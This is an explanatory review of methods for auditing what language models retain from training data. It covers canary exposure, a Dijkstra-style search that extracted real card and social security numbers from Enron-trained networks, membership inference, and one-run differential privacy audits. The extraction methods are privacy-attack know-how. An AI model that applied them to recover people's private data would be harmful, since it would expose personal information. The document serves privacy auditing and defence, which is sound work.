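# Auditing cross-document integration in trained models with planted canaries

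## What it means for a model to combine training documents

Cross-document integration occurs when a language model gives an answer that its training documents support together but that no single document supports. For example, one training document might contain the sentence "Mara Venn's locker is the blue one," and another, from an unrelated source, "The blue locker's code is 4831." No document states Mara's code directly. If the trained model answers 4831 when asked for Mara Venn's locker code, it has either combined the two documents or guessed correctly, which is very unlikely.

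Privacy researchers measure what a model retains of a single document by planting a canary in the training data. A canary is a synthetic record with a randomly chosen secret, and an auditor later tests how much of the secret the model can reproduce. A variant, the split canary, would have a secret that follows only from two or more separate documents taken together. Nobody appears to have published an audit built on split canaries, though most of the parts for one exist.

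### Tokens, weights and prompts

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

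p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose each digit is one token. After the words "Mara Venn's locker code is", a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "4", then 0.4 to "8", 0.9 to "3" and 0.9 to "1", so the probability of the full code 4831 is their product, 0.162. A model with no information about the locker and no preference among digits would assign the code 0.0001. An auditor who can read these probabilities doesn't have to wait for the model to print the code. Exposure, the usual score for a canary, is based on a similar comparison and rises as the true secret ranks higher among all possible secrets.

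The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are mostly numbers called weights. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. In pretraining, developers run the model over a corpus like this and repeatedly adjust the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, more selective set of texts. A training document is any single item, such as a web page or an email, used in either stage. The finished model has no copy of its training documents to consult, so whatever it retains about Mara's locker is in the weights.

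A model can also get the answer from its prompt, which is the text a user supplies along with the question. If the prompt contains both locker sentences, the model can answer by reading them, so a correct reply gives no information about training. The question tests whether the model combined training documents only when the prompt contains neither sentence.

### Three kinds of combination

The simplest kind of combination is assembling overlapping text, which takes hardly any reasoning. For example, if one web page quotes the first two sentences of a three-sentence notice and another quotes the last two, a model trained on both might reproduce the whole notice.

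The locker example requires chaining facts. The model has to connect Mara to the blue locker and the blue locker to the code. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call the unstated middle term, here the blue locker, the bridge entity.

A model can also infer a hidden value from many observations that each reveal little about it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and the model could then identify the city as Paris.

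These kinds of combination differ in what a search of the training data can find. When a model assembles a text, every word of the result is already in some document. When it chains facts, the answer is in the data but attached to something else. For example, a search for "4831" finds a sentence about a locker that doesn't mention Mara. When it infers a hidden value, the answer may not appear in any of the documents it was inferred from.

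The combination may also happen at different times, either while the model answers or during training. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela", with no written steps, presumably joins the two facts inside its forward pass, the single run of computation from the prompt to the next token. Evans suggests that in some of the inductive cases, part of the reasoning takes place during training, as the model learns a compact way to represent its data, so the weights would already hold the conclusion before anyone asks for it.

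In the locker example, an auditor could look for this difference by asking for the code with and without a chain of thought, meaning reasoning steps that the model writes out before it answers. If training has already linked Mara to 4831, the model should be able to give the code directly. If the weights hold only the two separate facts, the model may fail to answer directly but succeed with a chain of thought, because it can write that the locker is blue and then use that sentence to recall the code. Success with a chain of thought still counts as cross-document integration, because both facts came from the weights. It is not out-of-context reasoning, which Evans defines as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is absent from the context window (the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far).

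Evans concedes that with real-world facts, one often can't be sure whether a model inferred an answer or recalled it. For example, someone may have already written a sentence about Taylor Swift's birth year and Cela. This is a good reason to use invented people. If an auditor makes up Mara Venn and controls every document that mentions her, it is unlikely that some page already states her code.

### What is left after deletion

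The first practical reason to measure integration is that developers try to keep some knowledge out of their models by removing text from the training data. If a model can piece together a removed statement from the remaining text, the removal has failed, and searching the data for the statement won't reveal this.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) is the most thorough public test of such filtering. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and dangerous applications). Their stronger filter dropped any document that contained two or more terms from a list of suspect terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. On questions where the model had to score each possible answer without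 seeing the others, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. They also substantially resisted relearning the removed knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the filtered models' use of facts in the prompt separately from their recall of facts from the weights. They had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and asked the filtered models these questions with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Filtering had removed the facts from the weights without affecting the models' ability to use those facts when the prompt included them.

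These results are some evidence that models don't rebuild what a filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from only a small subset of the documents, and at this scale their results fit that view. Whatever hints survived were too few or too faint to lift the models above chance on the harder form of the test. But the filter was deliberately broad, and a rule that drops every document with two suspect words also drops many hints. Deleting one private fact about one person, while leaving the surrounding correspondence alone, removes far less. The benchmark also covers a whole field, so nobody knows which removed facts still had support in the retained text, whereas an auditor who planted a secret would know.

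A later theoretical paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), makes the gap more precise. It treats training as a channel from data to weights and proves that, when a filter catches every harmful document, the weights carry zero information about the removed sample. This result applies to the particular documents the filter removed, not to their subject, so harmless documents can still support the harmful task. In the locker case, a filter could delete every page that states Mara's code and still let through the two sentences that imply it.

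In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the corpus and also, at intervals during pretraining, trained the model to predict the unwanted text worse. At one billion parameters, this model needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained only on filtered data did. The gap may arise because the model trained only on filtered data had pieced medicine together from the rest of the corpus, or simply because active suppression makes relearning slower. A test aimed at integration could distinguish these explanations, which a relearning experiment can't.

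### What tests of single records miss

The second reason comes from privacy. Most tests of what a model has retained check one record at a time. Membership inference, for example, uses a model's behavior to decide whether a given record was in its training data. Such a test could come back positive for the sentence about Mara's blue locker, and nobody would mind, since the color of a locker is no secret. The same is true of a code for an unnamed person's locker. The harm comes from combining the two records, which links the code to Mara.

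Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) give a more realistic case in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob replies with a question about custody of the children, and later messages Charlie about the divorce. Deleting Alice's message leaves both of Bob's. His message to Charlie states the secret outright, and a reader who knows when people ask about custody can infer it from his reply to Alice. Software that looks for names or card numbers would not flag the custody question.

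Brown and colleagues make a related complaint about differential privacy, the main mathematical guarantee in this area. A training method A satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε means that no single record can change the result much. This protects Mara's code when only one document links her to the blue locker, because without that document nothing connects her to the code. Training with the document can therefore make the model at most e^ε times more likely to give her code than training without it. Repetition weakens this protection. If ten documents mention that Mara's locker is blue, the bound has to apply ten times over, and the factor becomes e^(10ε). At ε = 1, the factor rises from about 2.7 to about 22,000. In ordinary language, different people do repeat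 the same secret in different words. Brown and colleagues point to the more than 300 journalists who discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, among themselves for over a year before publication. They add that text doesn't divide naturally into records that each hold one person's information, so it is unclear what should count as "one record" in the definition.

Most research on AI privacy has studied other problems. In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed 1,322 AI privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They found that 92% covered memorization of training data or cryptographic protection of users' chats. The other topics on their list, which include inferring personal attributes, leaks through AI agents and gathering scattered information, together made up less than 8%.

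Some of the newest work on scattered information concerns AI agents, programs that act for a user and keep notes from one session to the next. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 synthetic cases. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and its booking code in another. The user later comes across a directory entry explaining that the code refers to a counseling program at a named clinic. Together, the sessions reveal that the user is going to counseling there on that day. Yang and colleagues kept a case only if none of three automated validators found the sensitive link in any single session and at least two found it in the full history.

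The agent then received an ordinary task that didn't call for the secret, such as drafting a message. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers stated the whole relation. Disclosure occurred in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases across six memory systems, in 22.9% when the prompt contained the entire history, and in none when it contained no history. These figures probably understate what the model could work out, because it was instructed not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need.

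In 207 cases, Yang and colleagues replaced the names and identifiers that tied the records together but left the service, site and date visible. Disclosure fell from 25.6% to 8.7% when the full history was laid out session by session, and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT, one of the memory systems. The sensitive values were still present, but the model had lost the means of connecting them, which a check on individual values would overlook.

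MemJoin still contrasts with cross-document integration, because the agent's records sit in an external store and the software copies some of them into the prompt when a task arrives. The model is not trained on the user's sessions, so its weights never change. The benchmark is good evidence that harmless records can combine into a harmful one, and that a model will sometimes combine them without being asked. It does not show how often a model does the same with documents it saw only in training, which is harder to test because nobody can look up which records the weights contain.

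### Canaries, canary strings and out-of-context reasoning

The word "canary" has another, easily confused use in this field. Makers of benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, often put a "canary string" in their files, which is a long identifier that should not appear anywhere else. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) cites BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks that each contain such a string. *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to benchmark quality, lists two purposes for the string. Developers can search for it and drop the files that contain it, and benchmark makers can use it to check whether a model has trained on their test.

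The first purpose depends on developers' cooperation, which has been inconsistent. According to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce the BIG-bench string, and Google uses other methods to filter out benchmark questions. The string also appears in blog posts about evaluation, so a model that reproduces it may not have been trained on the benchmark itself.

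Auditors add planted canaries to training data to measure what a model retains, whereas canary strings label documents that should stay out of training. A planted canary's secret is random, so the auditor knows how likely a model is to guess it by chance.

Planted canaries go back to *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini et al., 2018), which inserted randomly chosen word sequences into training text to test for unintended memorization. The concern was privacy, and each secret appeared whole in one record. Research on out-of-context reasoning started later, with questions about how models generalize rather than how much of a planted secret leaks. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) traces the term to 2023 work by Berglund and colleagues and follows it through experiments on whether fine-tuned models can describe their own trained behavior or carry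 a habit learned in one narrow domain into others. The conclusions in that research go beyond any single training document. A canary split across documents would have to combine a random secret with known odds, as in the privacy audits, with a conclusion that no document states, as in the reasoning experiments.

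## How exposure measures memorization of one planted secret

Exposure measures how much easier a planted secret is to guess for someone with access to the trained model. *The Secret Sharer* introduced the score, and recent papers still use it. They include *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) and *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which applies exposure to models that predict people's movements.

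Exposure compares the secret only with alternatives that would fit the same blank in the same sentence. The probability that the model gives to the secret would be a simpler score, but it means little without this comparison. A good model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data.

### Planting and ranking a secret

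The auditor first chooses a format, a fixed sentence with a blank, such as "Mara Venn's locker code is ____". The candidate set contains every possible way to fill the blank. A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates, from 0000 to 9999. The auditor then draws one at random, with each equally likely. Suppose the draw gives 4831. In this version of the locker example, a single document states Mara's code outright.

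Next, the auditor inserts the completed sentence into the training data. The number of insertions is the dose. An auditor can plant several canaries at different doses, from one insertion to hundreds, to see how memorization grows with repetition. The auditor then trains a model on this data with the same settings as the real model, because these settings affect how much it memorizes.

After training, the auditor fills the blank with each of the 10,000 codes in turn and computes the log-perplexity of each sentence x:

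Px(x) = −log₂ p(x) = Σᵢ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Log-perplexity expresses a probability in bits, and a lower value means a more probable sentence. The words before the blank add the same amount for every candidate, so only the digits affect the comparison. The digits add 2.6 bits if the model gives 4831 a probability of 0.162, as in the earlier example, and 13.3 bits if it gives every code the same probability. The auditor then sorts the candidates from lowest to highest log-perplexity, and the true secret's position is its rank.

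One of the original canaries was "The random number is 281265017". The trained model gave this sentence a log-perplexity of 14.63 bits, the lowest of all one billion candidates. The next lowest was 18.56 bits, for the sentence with 281265117, which differs in one digit and was about 15 times less probable.

### From rank to exposure

For a secret s and a candidate set R with |R| members,

exposure(s) = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank(s)

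The formula comes from counting guesses. Without the model, a person would need about |R|/2 guesses on average to find the secret. With the model, they can try the candidates in rank order and find it after rank(s) guesses. The model reduces the number of guesses by a factor of |R| / (2 × rank(s)). The base-2 logarithm of this factor is the exposure minus 1, and the definition omits the constant 1 for simplicity.

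For the four-digit code, the values are:

| Rank of the true code | Exposure in bits | Chance that an unseen code ranks this high or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 9.97 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,250 | 3.00 | 1 in 8 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 1 in 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | certain |

Each halving of the rank adds one bit of exposure. The maximum is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.29 bits. A code ranked 5,000th has an exposure of 1 even though the model is no help in finding it, since blind guessing would also take about 5,000 tries.

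### Why the secret has to be random

Language models assign higher probability to some numbers than to others. A model that was not trained on Mara's code might still rank 1234 first, because people often write 1234. If the auditor had picked 1234 by hand, its high rank would not be evidence of memorization.

Drawing the code at random solves this problem. If nothing in training depended on the draw, the auditor's code is equally likely to be anywhere in the model's ranking of the 10,000 codes, so it lands in the top k with probability k/10,000. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, prove more generally that a uniformly random secret independent of training ranks k-th or better with probability at most k/|R|. This holds for any model, so the auditor doesn't need to train a second one without the canary to know the false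 alarm rate.

An exposure of at least x bits requires a rank of |R|/2ˣ or better, so a secret the model never saw has about a 2⁻ˣ chance of reaching it. For example, an exposure of at least 10 bits would happen by luck about once in 1,000 draws.

The argument fails if the secret affects other training documents. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, and that a developer deleted every excerpt of her books from the training data. A model trained on the remaining data would still rank "Harry Potter" above the other names on the list, because reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles use it. A high rank is therefore evidence that the secret reached the training data somehow, but not that the model learned it from one particular document.

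Unseen secrets have a median exposure of 1, and a quarter of them reach 2. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) shows that their average exposure is higher, about 1.44 bits. Since every rank is equally likely, the average is log₂ |R| − (1/|R|) × log₂(|R|!). Stirling's approximation gives log₂(|R|!) ≈ |R| log₂ |R| − |R| log₂ e, so the average is about log₂ e ≈ 1.44. A few secrets that rank near the top by chance raise the average, so Jagielski prefers to report the median.

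Real models come close to this baseline. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a median exposure of 0.98 for four-digit codes, ranked among all 10,000 candidates, in models fine-tuned without canaries. When an auditor plants many canaries, some may score high by chance. Each unseen secret has a 1 in 64 chance of reaching 6 bits, so the chance that at least one of 64 independent secrets does is about 63%. A high median is therefore much stronger evidence of memorization than one high score out of 64.

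The random draw prevents false alarms, but exposure can still miss memorization when the model gives other codes a high probability regardless of the canary. Training may have made 4831 much more probable, but not enough to overtake 1234 and other common codes. *Truth Serum* (2022) corrects for this with reference models trained without the canary. It scores each candidate by its log-probability under the audited model minus its average log-probability under the reference models, so a code doesn't rank higher just because it is probable under every model. For six-digit secrets, this raised the average exposure from 3.1 to 7.4 bits. One random digit carries 3.3 bits, so the measured leak went from less than one digit to more than two.

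### When the candidate set is too large to list

An auditor can easily score 10,000 codes, and *The Secret Sharer* scored all one billion nine-digit numbers on a small model. It estimated that scoring all 10¹⁶ candidates for a 16-digit card number would take 4,100 GPU-years.

An auditor can estimate exposure by scoring a random sample of candidates instead of all of them. Exposure equals −log₂ of the fraction of candidates that score at least as well as the true secret, and the sample provides an estimate of that fraction. If 25 of 1,000 sampled candidates match or beat the secret, the estimated fraction is 2.5% and the estimated exposure is about 5.3 bits. Sampling works poorly for well-memorized secrets. If none of the 1,000 candidates matches or beats the secret, the auditor learns only that its exposure is probably around 10 bits or higher.

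The other method fits a curve to the sampled log-perplexities and extrapolates. The curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side. The area under the curve below the secret's log-perplexity estimates the fraction of candidates that score lower. The curve appeared to match the data almost perfectly, and a statistical test on a million samples found no significant difference. But a million samples provide little information about one-in-a-billion events, so very high exposure estimates depend on the assumption that log-perplexities still follow the curve far from the sampled values.

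These estimates can also exceed log₂ |R|, which a true exposure never does. This can help separate a secret that barely ranks first from one far ahead of every alternative. Tests with other kinds of random marks have the same difficulty with extreme results. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024), where rightholders randomly alter the documents they publish, the model's loss was often lower on the true version than on every sampled alternative.

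### Recovering the secret

If exposure is a good measure, a high value should mean that someone can recover the secret from the model. *The Secret Sharer* checks this with a search that looks for the top-ranked candidate without scoring the whole set.

The search treats the candidates as a tree that starts from an empty code and branches at each partial code, once for each possible next digit. The length of a branch is −log₂ of the probability the model gives that digit. The total length of the path to a complete code is the code's log-perplexity, so the shortest path leads to the top-ranked candidate. The search adapts Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. It always extends the shortest path found so far and stops when that path is a complete code.

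For example, suppose a model gives "0" a probability of 0.3 as the first digit, "4" a probability of 0.2, and every other digit 0.0625. After "0", it gives every digit a probability of 0.1. After "4", it gives each correct next digit of 4831 a probability of 0.9. The search extends "0" first, at 1.7 bits, but each continuation brings the total to 5.1 bits. It then returns to "4", at 2.3 bits, and follows 48 and 483 to 4831 at 2.8 bits, which is shorter than any other open path. The search queries the model five times.

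In the real test, the search found a nine-digit canary with about 100,000 queries, 10,000 times fewer than trying every number would take. The researchers then trained models that had memorized a canary to different degrees, with about 2³⁰ candidates in each case. Extraction always worked when the estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31. A threshold near 30 bits makes sense because, under the fitted curve, the expected number of candidates that rank above the canary falls below one at about 30 bits and is an eighth at 33.

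An outside attacker may be unable to run the search. It requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide, and the sentence around the secret.

### The original experiments

These experiments used recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The networks were tiny by current standards, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest.

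The smallest network had about 600,000 parameters and was trained on the Penn Treebank, a 5 MB collection of financial news. The researchers added one sentence containing a social security number to the data. When given the start of that sentence and the first few digits of the number, the trained network completed the rest. In another run, which used a tenth of the data, a canary reached an exposure of 3 after one pass and 8 after three passes.

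When the network was trained on a twentieth of the data, exposure peaked after ten passes, exactly when performance on unseen text was best, so memorization did not come from training for too long. Common methods for preventing overfitting, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, did not stop the search from extracting the canaries.

The researchers also trained a larger network on WikiText-103, 500 MB of Wikipedia articles. They inserted a canary five times, a sequence of eight random words from a vocabulary of 267,735, so its maximum exposure was about 144 bits. They then trained many versions of the network with different settings. The best-performing version memorized the canary well enough for extraction, but others with similar performance memorized it less. Developers could therefore use exposure to choose between training settings that perform similarly.

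The largest test was on Smart Compose, Google's system for suggesting how to finish a sentence in an email. It was trained on billions of word sequences from millions of users. Each canary had five or seven random words, and the middle one or three were the secret. Exposure was negligible at the lowest insertion counts and reached only about 10 bits after 10,000 insertions, far too little to extract the secret. By contrast, a translation model trained on only 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorized its canary after four insertions.

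*The Secret Sharer* describes the Smart Compose result as the canary being 1,000 times more likely than another random phrase. This is imprecise because exposure depends only on the canary's rank. An exposure of 10 bits means that about one in 1,000 alternatives was at least as likely as the canary, which could itself be much more or less than 1,000 times as likely as another random phrase.

In the last experiment, the researchers looked for secrets that nobody had planted. The Enron emails, which a US regulator released during its investigation of the company, contain real social security and credit card numbers. The researchers trained a separate network for each user who had sent such a number and measured the exposure of ten numbers in total. Their search recovered two credit card numbers, with estimated exposures of 52 and 48 bits, and one social security number, at 32 bits. These numbers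 weren't chosen at random for the test, so the exact odds for planted secrets don't apply, but extracting them is direct evidence that the networks had memorized them.

### Scores from different candidate sets

In the Enron test, the search recovered a social security number with an estimated exposure of 32 bits but failed to recover a card number with an estimated exposure of 36. There are far more possible card numbers than social security numbers. A nine-digit social security number has a maximum exposure of about 30 bits, so an estimate of 32 indicates that it ranks first among the candidates. A 16-digit card number has a maximum of about 53 bits, so at 36 bits more than 100,000 other numbers would still rank above it.

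The same problem affects any comparison across formats. A perfectly memorized secret scores 6 bits in a set of 64 candidates and 13.29 bits in a set of 10,000. An auditor comparing a split secret with one planted whole should therefore use the same candidate set for both.

Exposure needs careful interpretation when a secret is ranked against only a sample of the possible values. In some of their experiments, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained models that read images to type codes with 2⁴³ possible values, and ranked each true code against 19,999 sampled decoys. A code that ranks first has an exposure of about 14.29 bits, but this shows only that it outranked those decoys. Some of the trillions of untested codes might rank higher. For this reason, among others, they warn against comparing these scores directly with those for their four-digit codes. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues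 (2026) rank real personal details from student essays against decoys of the same type, which at least avoids ranking phone numbers against names.

Exposure also depends on how much surrounding text the auditor supplies. In *The Secret Sharer*, supplying the characters on both sides of a canary raised its average exposure from 6.1 to 7.5 bits in the same models.

### Ranking first and being generated

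A secret can rank first even if the model never prints it. In the search example above, 4831 is by far the most probable complete code, at 0.146. But greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next digit, would start with "0" and never produce it. Similarly, the original canary 281265017 ranked first among a billion numbers, yet the model's most probable first digit was 0.

Schwarzschild and colleagues measured this gap in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that reads text and images, after fine-tuning it on canaries that appeared 16 times each. The true code ranked first among the 20,000 candidates in 199 of 216 measurements, but greedy decoding produced it in only 73. The gap nearly closed after 32 appearances, when every code ranked first in all four models they tested and greedy decoding recovered between 96.3% and 100% of the codes.

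Many systems choose each token at random according to its probability, so a code that doesn't appear on one attempt may appear on another. A code with a probability of 0.146 appears at least once in ten independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − 0.146)¹⁰, or about 79%. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) studies how extraction rates grow with the number of attempts. An audit should report both exposure and generation tests, because exposure is better for detecting faint traces of a secret, while generation tests come closer to what an ordinary user might see.

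### Membership inference and differential privacy

Jagielski shows that exposure also describes the success of a membership inference attack. Suppose an attacker labels a sentence as training data whenever the model's loss on it, meaning its negative log-probability, is below some cutoff. Set the cutoff at the median loss of the planted canaries. Half of the canaries fall below it, so the attack's true positive rate is 50%. Its false positive rate is the share of unplanted alternatives that also fall below the cutoff, and the exposure of the median canary is approximately

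log₂(1 / false positive rate)

A median exposure of 7 bits therefore means that the attack catches half of the canaries while wrongly flagging only one in 128 alternatives.

This gives a link to differential privacy. If a training method satisfies differential privacy at level ε, the true positive rate of any such attack can be at most e^ε times its false positive rate. Putting in the 50% and rearranging gives

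ε ≥ ln 2 × (median exposure − 1)

The bound is zero at a median exposure of 1 bit, where the model has learned nothing. At 7 bits it is about 4.16, so a developer who claimed ε = 1 for that training run would be wrong. A valid audit also has to allow for sampling error, because the rates come from a limited number of canaries and alternatives. If each canary appeared four times, the auditor has to divide the bound by four, to about 1.04, because ε limits the effect of a single record.

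Under this bound, high exposure can disprove a privacy claim, but low exposure can't prove one. *The Secret Sharer* reports an exposure of 31.0 for a network trained without privacy protection. A network trained with differential privacy, but with so little noise that ε was one billion, had an exposure of only 2.8, even though an ε that large guarantees practically nothing.

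## What canary audits can prove and what distorts them

An exposure test randomizes the secret, while many privacy audits randomize which canaries enter the training data. The auditor writes a list of canaries and flips a coin for each one, including it in the training data on heads and withholding it on tails. After training, the auditor tests the model on every canary and guesses which ones were included.

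If training left no trace of the canaries, the auditor's guesses will be right about half the time, whatever method the auditor uses. With 100 canaries, luck alone would produce 65 or more correct guesses in only about 0.2% of audits. An auditor who gets 65 right therefore has good evidence that the model retained something.

### Guessing how the coins landed

Each guess is a membership inference, which *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) describes as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the canary was not in the training data. In the simplest version, the auditor rejects that hypothesis if the model's loss on the canary is below a cutoff. A stricter cutoff flags fewer canaries, both planted and withheld, so researchers often fix the false positive rate (the share of withheld canaries flagged by mistake) at 1% and compare true positive rates.

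The coin flips matter because included and withheld records may otherwise differ for reasons unrelated to training. Suppose an auditor includes locker notices from 2023 and withholds notices from 2026. The model might give the older notices a lower loss because most of its other data dates from the same period. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the apparent success of earlier membership tests on language models to such differences.

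An auditor can also check whether the planted and withheld canaries differ. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers and withheld 1,000 similar ones. They found no significant difference between the groups in the length of the secrets or in the mix of emails and phone numbers. But such checks cover only the properties the auditor thought to compare, while assigning canaries by coin flip balances every property on average.

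### From correct guesses to a bound on ε

Differential privacy at level ε limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Practical versions add a second parameter, δ, which allows for a small probability of failure, such as 0.00001. The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which limits each example's contribution to an update and then adds random noise.

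A mathematical proof gives an upper limit on ε for such a method, but the proof may be loose or the software may contain a bug. An audit measures leakage to get a lower limit on ε. If the audit's lower limit is above the proof's upper limit, the proof or the code contains a mistake.

Bayes' rule links the auditor's guesses to ε. Before seeing the model, the auditor gives even odds that a canary is in the data. Seeing the model can change these odds by a factor of at most e^ε, because no model is more than e^ε times as likely with the canary as without it. So the auditor's guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), ignoring δ.

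| ε | Highest possible chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

Older audits tested one canary at a time and trained the model hundreds or thousands of times, with and without it, which is impractical for a large language model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed that an auditor can instead flip a coin to decide whether to include each of many canaries, then train once. This made the analysis harder because all the canaries affect the same model, so the auditor's guesses about which ones were included aren't independent. Treating the canaries as a group would not help much, since the privacy limit for a group grows in proportion to its size.

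Their proof takes the canaries one by one. Even if the auditor knows the trained model and how all the earlier coins landed, the next coin is still random, and the e^ε limit still applies to it. The number of correct guesses therefore behaves no better than a series of independent guesses that are each right with the highest possible probability. For r guesses and any number v,

Pr[at least v correct] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, e^ε / (e^ε + 1)) ≥ v]

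plus a small term that depends on δ. This holds for any training method, and the auditor doesn't have to guess about every canary. It usually makes sense to guess "included" for the canaries with the highest scores, "withheld" for those with the lowest, and to skip the rest.

For example, suppose an auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. If ε were 1, the auditor would get at least 90 right in fewer than one in 30,000 audits, so the auditor can reject that value. At the usual 95% confidence level, the auditor can reject values up to about 1.6, and so reports ε ≥ 1.6. The 90% success rate alone would suggest 2.2, but some of the correct guesses may be luck.

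The number of guesses also limits how high a lower bound on ε an audit can give. Even if all 100 guesses in an audit are correct, the bound is only about 3.5 at 95% confidence, so an audit this small could never disprove a claim that ε is 4. Steinke and colleagues calculate that 10,000 guesses at the highest success rate allowed by ε = 4 give a bound of 3.87.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained an image classifier on the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, and used 5,000 canaries. For methods with proven limits of ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The canaries lowered the classifier's accuracy from 78% to 76% at ε = 8. These bounds come from an unusually powerful auditor, who could see every intermediate step of training and insert artificial updates instead of pictures. An auditor who could only add pictures and examine the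 final model got weaker results, especially when the training data also included many ordinary pictures. The researchers also tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which they acknowledge makes the stated confidence somewhat too high.

### Leaks that a single run can miss

The gap between 1.8 and 4 could mean that the method is more private than its proof guarantees, or that the audit missed some of the leakage. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, proved that there are leaks no single-run audit can detect, however well the auditor guesses. They give three simple examples of algorithms with such leaks, and none of the three algorithms is differentially private at any finite ε.

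The first algorithm picks one record at random and publishes it. This fully exposes one person's record, but an auditor who has to guess about many records learns nothing about the others. Another algorithm publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. A single run will most likely publish nothing, so the audit will find no leak.

In the last example, each record is a 0 or a 1, and the algorithm publishes only whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Someone who knows every record but one can work out the missing record, but an auditor who knows none of them can guess any single record no better than by flipping a coin. So an output can reveal a fact about several records together without revealing anything about any one of them, and an audit that scores records one at a time would miss it. Cross-document integration raises a similar problem, since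 the sensitive fact follows only from the records taken together.

Keinan and colleagues call this last problem interference, and think it is a major obstacle when auditing DP-SGD. It takes a milder form in ordinary training, where training on one canary also lowers the loss on similar canaries, so a withheld canary can look as if it had been in the data.

Dagréou and colleagues calculate how canaries affect each other in least squares regression, which fits a linear formula to data. Adding one canary changes the loss on another in proportion to x₁ᵀK⁻¹x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the canaries' input features and K summarizes the rest of the data. The change is zero when the canaries are orthogonal in this sense, meaning that they shift the fitted formula in unrelated directions. Their method, IBIS, searches for canaries that strongly affect their own scores but barely affect each other's. On small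 image classifiers, it detected more leakage than earlier methods with as little as a hundredth of the computation. They did not test it on language models.

### Canaries built from rare tokens

The auditor's choice of canaries can matter more than the statistics. Panda and colleagues noticed that developers who planted canaries in large models reported little memorization, while researchers who attacked such models recovered plenty of training text. They attribute the difference to the canaries, since the developers had used strings of random tokens, whereas the attackers found whatever text was easiest to extract.

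They therefore designed canaries that a model should find easy to memorize. Each one had an ordinary passage from the test data as its prefix and a single token as its secret. They chose the secrets in several ways:

- the rarest tokens in the training data
- pairs of tokens that almost never occur in sequence, which make a slightly longer secret
- the tokens that the model itself considered least likely to come next
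- new tokens that they added to the model's vocabulary and used nowhere else

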